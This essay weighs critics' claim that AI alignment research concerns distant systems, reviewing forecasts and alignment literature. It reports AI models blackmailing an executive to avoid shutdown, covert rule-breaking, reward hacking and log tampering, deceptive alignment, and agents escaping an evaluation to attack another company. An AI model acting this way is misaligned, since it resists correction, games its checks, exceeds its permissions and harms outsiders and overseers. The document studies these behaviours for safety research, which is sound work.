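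No step in Bostrom's argument depends on a date. He notes that people have expected machines of human-level intelligence since the 1940s, usually within about twenty years, and that the expected date has moved back by a year every year. He thinks the risk would deserve the utmost seriousness even if its probability were only moderately small. He does assume that superhuman machines would follow soon after human-level ones, which would leave little time to learn from milder failures.

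The critics' objection that this work is speculative applies better here than their objection that it concerns the distant future. If a dangerous system would behave well during testing, good test results cannot show that a system is safe, and it becomes hard to say what evidence should reassure anyone.

### The 2014 research agenda

Soares and Fallenstein's work comes closest to what critics describe. They wrote that, barring catastrophe, progress in AI would one day produce agents that match or exceed human general intelligence, and that superintelligence would probably follow. In a later version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2017), they conceded that such systems might be decades away but still thought it prudent to start early, because the technical challenges looked formidable.

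Soares and Fallenstein divide the work into reliable agent designs, error tolerance and value specification, and these depend on powerful systems to different degrees. Reliable agent design includes two unusual problems:

- logical uncertainty, or how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not had time to work out;
- Vingean reflection, or how an agent could justifiably trust a successor more intelligent than itself, when it cannot predict exactly what the successor will do.

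Both problems matter for agents that reason about their own reasoning and build better agents, but neither seems relevant to a tool that ranks job applicants.

Error tolerance is about systems that people can still correct after giving them the wrong objective. Burden and colleagues describe a result by Soares and others about a system with an off switch, whose designers have to decide how much it should value being switched off. If the value is too low, the system will resist, and if it is too high, the system will try to make its overseers press the switch. If the designers make it indifferent to being switched off, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the outcome is less than excellent. All three difficulties assume a system that can take its off switch into account when planning.

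The problem of value specification arises even with much less powerful systems. An employer who has to tell a screening tool what makes a good worker already faces a version of it. So premise 1 is true of most of this agenda but not all of it.

Theoretical alignment research is harder to do when the systems it concerns are distant. A reader commenting on *MIRI's technical research agenda* on LessWrong, an online forum, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capabilities existed. The reader thought that safety and capabilities had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. This objection is better than the one about overpopulation on Mars because it does not depend on the danger being remote or unlikely. It implies that researchers should work on the most capable systems they have.

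### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith tried to make the argument work with weaker assumptions. He does not rely on rapid self-improvement, on a single system that dominates the world, or on the idea that AI systems maximise a utility function. He considers systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems:

- advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion;
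- agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world;
- strategic awareness: those models represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gave each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
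| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
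| This scales up until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers subjective and highly unstable, and says his main purpose is to lay out the argument so that people can debate it.

Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see whether he was right. The date affects the result only through the first premise, that APS systems will exist by then. If his other numbers stay the same, the risk is about 8% if that premise is certain and about 0.8% if it has a 10% chance of being true. Evidence that such systems are distant would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe by 2070 without refuting the later premises.

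Carlsmith's argument does, however, depend on planning and strategic awareness. A nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but the contamination does not try to stop the clean-up. Carlsmith argues that systems that do not seek power can do a great deal of harm, but only as much as their existing power allows, and that they will not resist when people intervene. He therefore treats power-seeking as the most likely route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe. He presumes powerful planners for this danger, but does not claim that alignment is only about it, and he says that other kinds of misalignment, and AI's failures to uphold important social values, are also worth addressing.

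### The turn to existing methods

According to Burden and colleagues, the field entered a new period shortly after Bostrom's book. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, had given researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like, and the largely theoretical field began to do more experiments.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set the tone in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and thought that nobody needed extreme scenarios to discuss them productively. They illustrated five problems with an office cleaning robot:

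- side effects: it knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way;
- reward hacking: if it earns reward for seeing no mess, it covers its camera;
- scalable oversight: it has to learn which stray objects are rubbish without asking its owner about each one;
- safe exploration: while experimenting with its mop, it puts a wet one in an electrical socket;
- distributional shift: habits it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

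None of these requires superintelligence, or even a very capable robot. Taylor and colleagues (2016), writing for MIRI, similarly proposed eight research areas for advanced machine-learning systems and noted that many of them already interested the wider machine-learning community.

In a 2016 essay, Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, gave a reason for working with existing methods even if the main worry is AGI. He considered the possibility that developers would build "prosaic" AGI, using techniques much like those they already had and without any fundamental discovery about intelligence. If that is possible, researchers can begin to test safety techniques on existing systems, and may not have long to do it.

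Christiano's definition of alignment does not mention capability either. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he said that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what we want it to do. An assistant can meet or fail this standard whether it is clumsy or brilliant. But the standard example of failure he gave was a system that works against humanity because it wants there to be lots of paperclips in the long run, so concern about future systems still motivated the work.

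Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the idea in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. The researchers trained a second model to predict these choices and used its predictions as the robot's reward. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot learned to do a backflip, for which a reward is hard to write by hand. OpenAI reported that in a different task, a simulated gripper learned to move between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The system was far too simple to plan a deception, but it learned behaviour that looked right to its raters without doing what they wanted. OpenAI later used versions of this method to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

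Raji and Dobbe (2020), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, criticised the 2016 agenda for how it accounts for failures in existing systems, rather than for focusing on distant ones. They compared its categories with real incidents and found that they captured some of what had gone wrong. But the agenda defines an accident as a departure from the designer's intentions, which leaves out many of the ways real systems fail. Raji and Dobbe called for a sociotechnical account, covering the organisations and people around a system as well as its software.

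A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates the difference. An Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, which fits the 2016 category of distributional shift fairly well. But it also found that Uber had turned off the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving. The company had recently reduced the crew from two operators to one, and that operator was looking at her phone. A researcher looking for flaws in the learning algorithm would miss Uber's decisions about braking and staffing.

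Raji and Dobbe therefore support the complaint that alignment researchers treat harm as a technical fault. The agenda they criticise, *Concrete Problems*, may be too abstract, but it was about ordinary machine learning rather than superintelligence, so their criticism does not support premise 1.

### When a proxy leaves something out

The claim that people seldom manage to write down everything they want does not depend on powerful systems, but capability might change how much harm results. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* uses the example of the cartoon scene in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, but Mickey would also assign −10 to a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 to somebody's death. A feeble broom scored only on the cauldron would be useful, but a tireless one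 floods the workshop.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this must happen. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing together indefinitely. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. The robot then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy score. Its choices don't depend on the person's actual utility, which is how good the person considers the state of the world to be.

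Their main theorem has the following conditions:

- the proxy leaves out at least one thing the person values, and nobody updates it;
- every attribute uses up some of the limited resources, so the robot can reduce one to increase another;
- at any given level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set, which rules out worlds where one attribute can grow or shrink forever while utility stays up;
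- an attribute that the proxy omits can fall far enough;
- the robot continues until it reaches the highest possible proxy score, or approaches it as closely as we like.

Under these conditions, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level, however low, provided that the omitted attribute can fall low enough. For any level of utility, one of the possible states that are at least that good has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot could reduce the omitted attribute slightly and use the resources to increase something in the proxy. The new state would have a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so its utility must be below the chosen level. A robot that keeps improving its score must therefore eventually bring utility below that level.

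A smaller numerical example, not from their paper, shows the effect. Suppose someone values two things, *a* and *b*, and the true value of a state is ln *a* + ln *b*. The total *a* + *b* cannot exceed 10, and the proxy is *a* alone. The world starts at (2, 2).

| *a* (the proxy score) | *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

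At first the system uses spare resources to raise *a* from 2 to 8 without changing *b*, and the person is much better off. After that, every gain in *a* comes out of *b*, and the true value falls. When *a* reaches about 9.58, the whole improvement is gone, although the proxy score has risen throughout. The best state would have been (5, 5), with a value of 3.22, but the proxy gives the system no reason to stop there.

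The objective has the same flaw in every row: it omits *b*. Mild optimisation still helps, but strong optimisation is ruinous, so power determines the size of the harm. Someone who tested only a weak system would see just the first two rows and might conclude that the objective was good.

In this example, if a law or a physical limit, for instance, kept *b* from falling below 1, the system would stop at (9, 1), and the person would still be better off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can gain if the proxy covers the full state of the world, or if people revise it as the system works. They therefore recommend treating the design of objectives as a continuing process.

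This result partly supports both sides. The robot in the model has no strategic awareness, does not deceive anyone and could exist in any year. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a recommender system with four valued attributes, and its total value rises and then falls whichever two the proxy includes. But they guarantee disaster only for a system that optimises without limit, and they do not say how soon the decline begins. Real systems usually optimise far less than that, and their owners can change the objective. Disaster becomes more likely when the owners do not notice the decline, profit from it, or can no longer intervene. Only the last condition requires the kind of system Bostrom and Carlsmith describe.

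### Would a long-term planner win?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accepted that future AI might far outperform people in many fields but doubted that it would take control. They argued that a takeover requires two hypotheses to be true: there will be a powerful AI with long-term goals, and in several key areas only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. The second is necessary because humans could otherwise oppose a rogue planner with the help of AI systems that pursue short-term goals, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or designing a bridge.

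Barak and Edelman gave several reasons to doubt the second hypothesis. One is that intelligence becomes less useful as plans get longer, because the world is chaotic. Elaborate weather models easily beat simple ones over a few days but have little advantage over longer periods. Barak and Edelman expected the same of business and politics. They cited Swedish army entrance tests, on which the heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. If raw reasoning ability were the key to long-term strategy, they would have expected leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

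Another reason is that long tasks are hard to train on. Suppose a system receives a reward only after a long series of actions, each with a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It would get through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would almost never receive a signal to learn from. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short tasks. They also saw no reason why such training should consistently produce the same long-term goal, such as taking over the world. They noted that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. That has since changed, as developers now use it to train their leading models in programming and other complex work.

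In the most detailed reply on LessWrong, a commenter agreed that AI would probably be best at short, well-defined tasks and that takeover was less likely than not. The commenter still put the risk at 10% to 20% and described two ways long-term goals could emerge without anyone asking for them.

One scenario begins with a company that rewards an AI system that writes code for good results in the first hour after it releases new code. This also rewards code that hides problems, for example by tampering with logs. When the company discovers the tampering weeks later, it trains the system not to do it again. The system may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people would later discover. In the second case, the company has accidentally lengthened the system's planning horizon. The commenter's "wild guess" was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind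 if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

The other is deceptive alignment. A system that happened to acquire almost any long-term goal during training would have a reason to perform well, because training would otherwise change the goal. Developers could then infer little about the system's goal from its good performance. The commenter gave this a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem that simple fixes would not solve.

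Edelman, replying on the forum as benedelman, conceded that the evidence about executives might be the weakest part of the essay, and that the argument should lower some people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe without ruling it out. But he thought the second hypothesis required deceptive systems to appear extremely consistently, and that people would discover some of their tampering. He expected companies to act then, since a dishonest AI would hurt the company using it much as a dishonest accountant would. Another commenter expected most of the harm to fall on outsiders, as it does with carbon emissions, and thought companies would settle for training away the visible symptoms. Edelman accepted that this would be convincing if the harm did fall almost entirely on others, but was very unsure whether it would.

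Both sides assume very capable AI for the sake of argument, so their dispute is about planning and institutions. If Barak and Edelman are right, the case for expecting an AI takeover is much weaker, but proxies still fail. They admit in a footnote that a system trained on a short-term measure may exploit it too far, although they expect standard techniques to correct this.

### Experiments on current models

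By 2025 researchers could look for some of these behaviours in products people were already using. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested sixteen models from several developers as email assistants at a fictional company. In one scenario the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

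The researchers deliberately built a scenario that left models few other options, so these rates don't measure how often models behave like this in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55.1%) than when it stated that it was a test (6.5%). The researchers knew of no real deployment in which a model had done this. They urged caution about giving current models sensitive information with little supervision, but they were mainly concerned about what could happen as models received more autonomy.

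*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a joint project by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, tested a way to reduce such behaviour. The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model secretly broke a rule or withheld relevant information, across 26 evaluations. After they trained models to read and reason about a set of principles against deception before acting, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. Part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests, because models acted covertly less often when they reasoned that they were being evaluated. The researchers worry about future, highly capable systems that secretly pursue their own goals, and use current models to study how to prevent this.

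Betley and colleagues found a failure with more immediate consequences, which they first reported in 2025 as *Emergent Misalignment* and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The answers about enslaving humans recall the older literature, but any company that adapts a model to a narrow task could cause a similar problem today.

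Some recent work isn't about future systems. For example, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied discrimination against job applicants in hiring decisions.

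## Are the systems in question still distant?

Survey data once supported premise 2, that very powerful systems are distant or speculative. In March 2016, at the request of Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 193 of its fellows when we will achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them answered. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts see AI as a threat to humanity.

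Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had inferred how worried experts were about superintelligence from when they expected it to arrive. Russell had taken the survey himself and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reasoning would count him as unworried. They quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument does not assume "we are on the threshold of a big breakthrough", and added that Bostrom thought the usual expert estimates gave too little weight to late dates. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

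Dafoe and Russell were right about Bostrom's argument but less careful with their own evidence. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad for humanity. That survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, dates from 2012 and 2013. Only 29 of its 170 respondents were on the most-cited list, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), and the largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI. Etzioni had the better sample of AI researchers in general, but he asked the less relevant question.

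Etzioni told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI in the "50-year-plus, 100-year-plus time frame". His argument for waiting therefore depended on when such AI might arrive, in a way that Bostrom's argument for starting did not, and it gets weaker if that AI is expected sooner.

### What forecasters now expect

Many people in the field now expect very powerful systems sooner than they once did. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says that researchers used to expect AI in "decades or centuries" and that it might now take only a few years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

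The main published forecasts come from very different groups. AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveys people who have published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the next one, for which AI Impacts collected responses in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers a standing panel of specialists and of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead give their own estimates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Metaculus is a public website where anyone can enter a forecast, and its figures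 below come from its list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026.

| Forecast | Asked | Event | Who answered | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 1,714 researchers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 774 researchers | 2116 |
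| AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | Every task | 1,580 researchers in the whole survey | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | Every occupation | As above | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | More than half of the panel agree that AGI exists | Experts on the panel | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 |
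| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |

These years are forecasts of different things. Even within one AI Impacts survey, the forecasts for when machines could do every task and every occupation are 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. The people who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, which may have changed their expectations. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the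 survey asked only about feasibility.

Forecasts also depend on how the survey asks about timing. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated the probability that machines could do every task by certain fixed years, and their answers imply a 50% chance within 34 years. The other half estimated the year by which that probability would reach certain fixed levels, and their answers imply a 50% chance within 17 years. AI Impacts gives the two versions equal weight. For a short summary, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests pooling the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range is wide enough to support both the view that such systems are distant and the view that they will arrive before today's students retire.

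The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as outperforming the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, according to Lee's (2026) Korean comparison of forecasts, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. This standard leaves out physical labour and allows a higher price than AI Impacts does, yet the panel's date is eight years later than the 2042 estimate for every task. The gap is probably due to who answered and how each group worded the question. Lee also points out that the *State of AI Report*, published in October 2026, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody will be able to say whether the prediction came true.

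Kokotajlo's milestone concerns a single profession, so he could be right about 2028 and AI Impacts' respondents could be right about 2042. None of these forecasters said when systems like the ones Carlsmith describes will exist, which is what premise 2 depends on. Those systems would have to excel only at some tasks that confer power. In 2023 AI Impacts' respondents expected to wait 17 years for a machine that could wire a new house, a skill that a system good at persuasion and military strategy might never need. Machines might also do every task on request without having any long-term goals, a possibility Barak and Edelman take seriously.

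### Reasons to believe the short estimates, and reasons for doubt

Most of the newest forecasts are earlier still. Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The previous December, he had said it might be five to ten years away. In November METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, published a report on Anthropic's internal progress, and several forecasters shortened their timelines in response. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz sees a somewhat less than 50% chance that a superintelligence able to automate all AI research will exist in 2027, and he thinks people who treat that as the baseline are overreacting.

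Much of this shift comes from progress in software. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In April 2026 Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Over two years, that raises the horizon's projected growth from about 21-fold to 64-fold.

Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder from managing tasks that take a person three years to managing tasks that take one. He did so because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. On a simple extrapolation, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The forecast depends as much on judgements like this as on the measurements.

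*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) collects what the companies report about themselves. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labour. These figures measure how much of the work AI carries out, but are little evidence of who decides what is worth doing. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the longest AI research tasks the best systems can do take experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. Some tentative extrapolations in the same paper suggest that by mid-2028 systems could do projects that take experts several months.

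AI research may be unusually easy to automate, however, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and takes place inside companies with excellent data on their own work. Faster progress there might not carry over to medicine or management. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 52.4% of them thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In response to a separate question, 22.3% of answers said AGI already exists, which shows how little agreement there is about what counts as AGI. Hassabis lists continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems. He has also admitted to using urgent language partly to make governments and economists take the technology seriously, which is a reason to discount his dates a little. People who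 regard AI as a normal technology expect its effects to arrive slowly even if its capabilities advance quickly.

Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that 50 Nordic researchers and experts answered a newspaper's questions about an AI catastrophe before 2050. Some called the evidence very weak, and others said nobody knew enough to make an estimate. Etzioni took a more useful approach by naming some signs that would suggest AGI was near. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, lists them as AI doctors, fully self-driving cars, success at limited versions of the Turing test, and systems that formulate learning problems automatically. AI systems at the leading companies now produce training data and supply the reward signal for other models. That is a step towards the last sign, although people may still have designed the learning problem.

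People on both sides of the debate have made bad predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. Four of the five it had settled by September were wrong, including one that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. But *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had been much too slow, AI experts too slow, and company leaders only slightly too fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on the institute's panel expected the best system to score 14% on one difficult programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after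 the survey closed.

The two records are compatible because people who name a date for a dramatic advance tend to expect it too early, while the typical expert has recently expected progress too late. For example, the ledger counts the prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as a miss, but about a year later Anthropic reported roughly that share for its own codebase. Eighteen months is a short test, though, and forecasting benchmark results accurately does not show that someone can predict a system that has never existed.

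Survey samples can be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI. AI Impacts suspects its latest sample has too few researchers from the leading companies, since these companies now publish less in the venues it recruits from. About 10% of the people it invited replied.

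Premise 2 also needs more than a late central estimate to justify calling these systems "distant". The 2023 respondents who gave even odds by 2047 also gave a 10% chance by 2027. Someone can think that dangerous systems will probably take decades and still think it reckless to plan as though they certainly will. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts and finds none of them especially reliable, so AGI before 2030 remains a realistic possibility, though nobody has shown that it will happen. This uncertainty is enough to reject the claim that such systems are known to be distant, but it doesn't show that they are less speculative than the critics say.

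### What agents did without permission in 2026

Another kind of evidence comes from what AI systems have already done. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that somebody had attacked its systems a few days earlier. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking abilities.

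OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR published the results of a brief independent investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, whereas NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes them as "ganging up" on another AI firm, which suggests hostility. On METR's account, the agents resemble the boat in CoastRunners more than the paperclip maximiser.

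The incident shows that present systems can coordinate in large numbers, leave the area their developer assigned them and damage an outside organisation. Concern about such behaviour therefore doesn't depend on assuming superintelligence. The incident also shows that a developer can fail for days to notice what its agents have done, since the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

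A sceptic can accept all of this and still see an ordinary failure of engineering and management. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, its barriers failed, and people contained the agents once they found out. The sceptic would then see the remedy as better isolation and monitoring, along with legal responsibility for the damage, much as for a chemical leak. METR's account of the motive does not support the idea that the agents wanted lasting power.

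Researchers who worry about takeover can reply that the agents did not need such a goal to cause harm, and that a more capable group pursuing a score might be harder to detect and stop. The coordination also matters for Barak and Edelman's argument, which relies on people using other AI systems to oppose a rogue one. If agents readily join each other's schemes, those systems may be less dependable than the argument requires. But the agents at OpenAI were all involved in the same evaluation, so the incident doesn't show whether a system assigned to guard against them would have joined in. It also doesn't show whether a far more capable system would form long-term goals and hide them.

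### How timelines change the choice of research

The forecasts affect which research is worth doing, even for people who agree about the danger. Suppose a theory of how an agent could trust a more intelligent successor would take 15 years to complete, and would be worth 100 units if it were ready before the first dangerous systems. With an 80% chance of having those 15 years, its expected value is 80 units. With a 20% chance, its expected value is 20 units, and a researcher might do better to test and monitor the models that exist now.

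This calculation treats an unfinished theory as worthless. Defenders of theoretical work argue that researchers could hand it to AI systems, which might finish in months what would have taken people decades. Even a very incomplete theory would let human researchers direct that work instead of relying on the systems' own judgement about what to study. If a half-finished theory is worth 50 units in the example, shorter timelines reduce the expected value only from 90 to 60. If it is worth 10, the value falls from 82 to 28. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a partial result is worth.

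Some evidence suggests that handing the research to AI systems could work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI systems, working on their own, produced better solutions to one AI safety research problem than human experts did. But AI systems do best where success is easy to measure, and it is hard to measure whether a theory of trustworthy successors is correct. People would also be relying on AI systems to develop the theory they need to decide which AI systems to trust.

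Access could be another obstacle. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced research abilities for internal use. If those 17 are right, a university theorist could prepare a research problem for AI systems that she will never be allowed to use.

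Critics object that although some theory is better than none, time spent on it is unavailable for testing current models or for policy work. Misdirected theory could even mislead the AI systems that later build on it. Critics also suspect motivated reasoning, since people who have invested years in slow research have an interest in believing that short timelines do not devalue it. That suspicion may be fair, but it would apply equally to anyone whose favourite research produces results quickly.

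A different defence does not depend on timelines. Another forum post, *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*, argues that if nothing can reduce the risk in the near term, researchers lose nothing by choosing slow projects, however unlikely they are to finish them. The reasoning is valid, but the post does not accept its starting assumption. A commenter objected that nobody could be confident of that assumption, because people had tried so few near-term approaches.

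Long timelines, too, give reasons both for and against doing theory now. If machines cannot do every job until 2098, there is time for slow work, but people in 2060 will know much more than we do about the systems they need to control. Theory written before the technology exists may therefore be premature, though waiting until just before it arrives may leave too little time. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan should work if the decisive events come in 2027 and should have a fallback if they don't, which favours spreading effort over both kinds of research.

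Short timelines would also affect slow work on present harms. Mobley's case against Workday, for example, was still undecided after three years. If AI changes hiring completely before the courts settle such cases, the rulings may apply to software nobody uses any more, though they could still establish who is responsible for an automated decision.

### What "near-term" now means

Without a clear date for very powerful systems, the terms "near-term" and "long-term" are harder to apply. In September 2026, Christiano warned of a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). On Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions, his concern still involves much more advanced capabilities, very extreme effects and uncertainty, but he warns that those effects could begin soon.

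Some experts already rate near-term and long-term concerns over the same period. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a June 2026 study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and loss of privacy to cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Researchers who expect powerful machines do not necessarily worry about them most. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought so of powerful AI with badly chosen goals, according to Portfolio.

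People who expect the 2098 date can still call takeover research long-term in every sense, and some moral arguments for prioritizing present harms do not depend on dates. But critics who want funding for audits of hiring software can no longer make their case just by asking funders to focus on the near term, because many takeover researchers now make the same request.

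## Does attention to future risk take attention from present harms?

Premise 3 of the critics' case, that long-range work displaces work on present harms, matters more if both kinds of work need the same year's money. Nobody can test this premise directly, because nobody knows what researchers, funders and politicians would otherwise have done. Suppose a foundation raises its spending on audits of hiring software from $10 million to $12 million and its spending on takeover research from $5 million to $30 million. The auditors have more money than before, but if the foundation would have given them $15 million had it not funded the takeover research, that research has still displaced some of their funding. A cut in their budget would not prove displacement either, because the foundation might have lost interest in hiring software for another reason.

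Displacement could also happen in parliaments without happening among voters, or in universities without happening in philanthropy.

### Public concern

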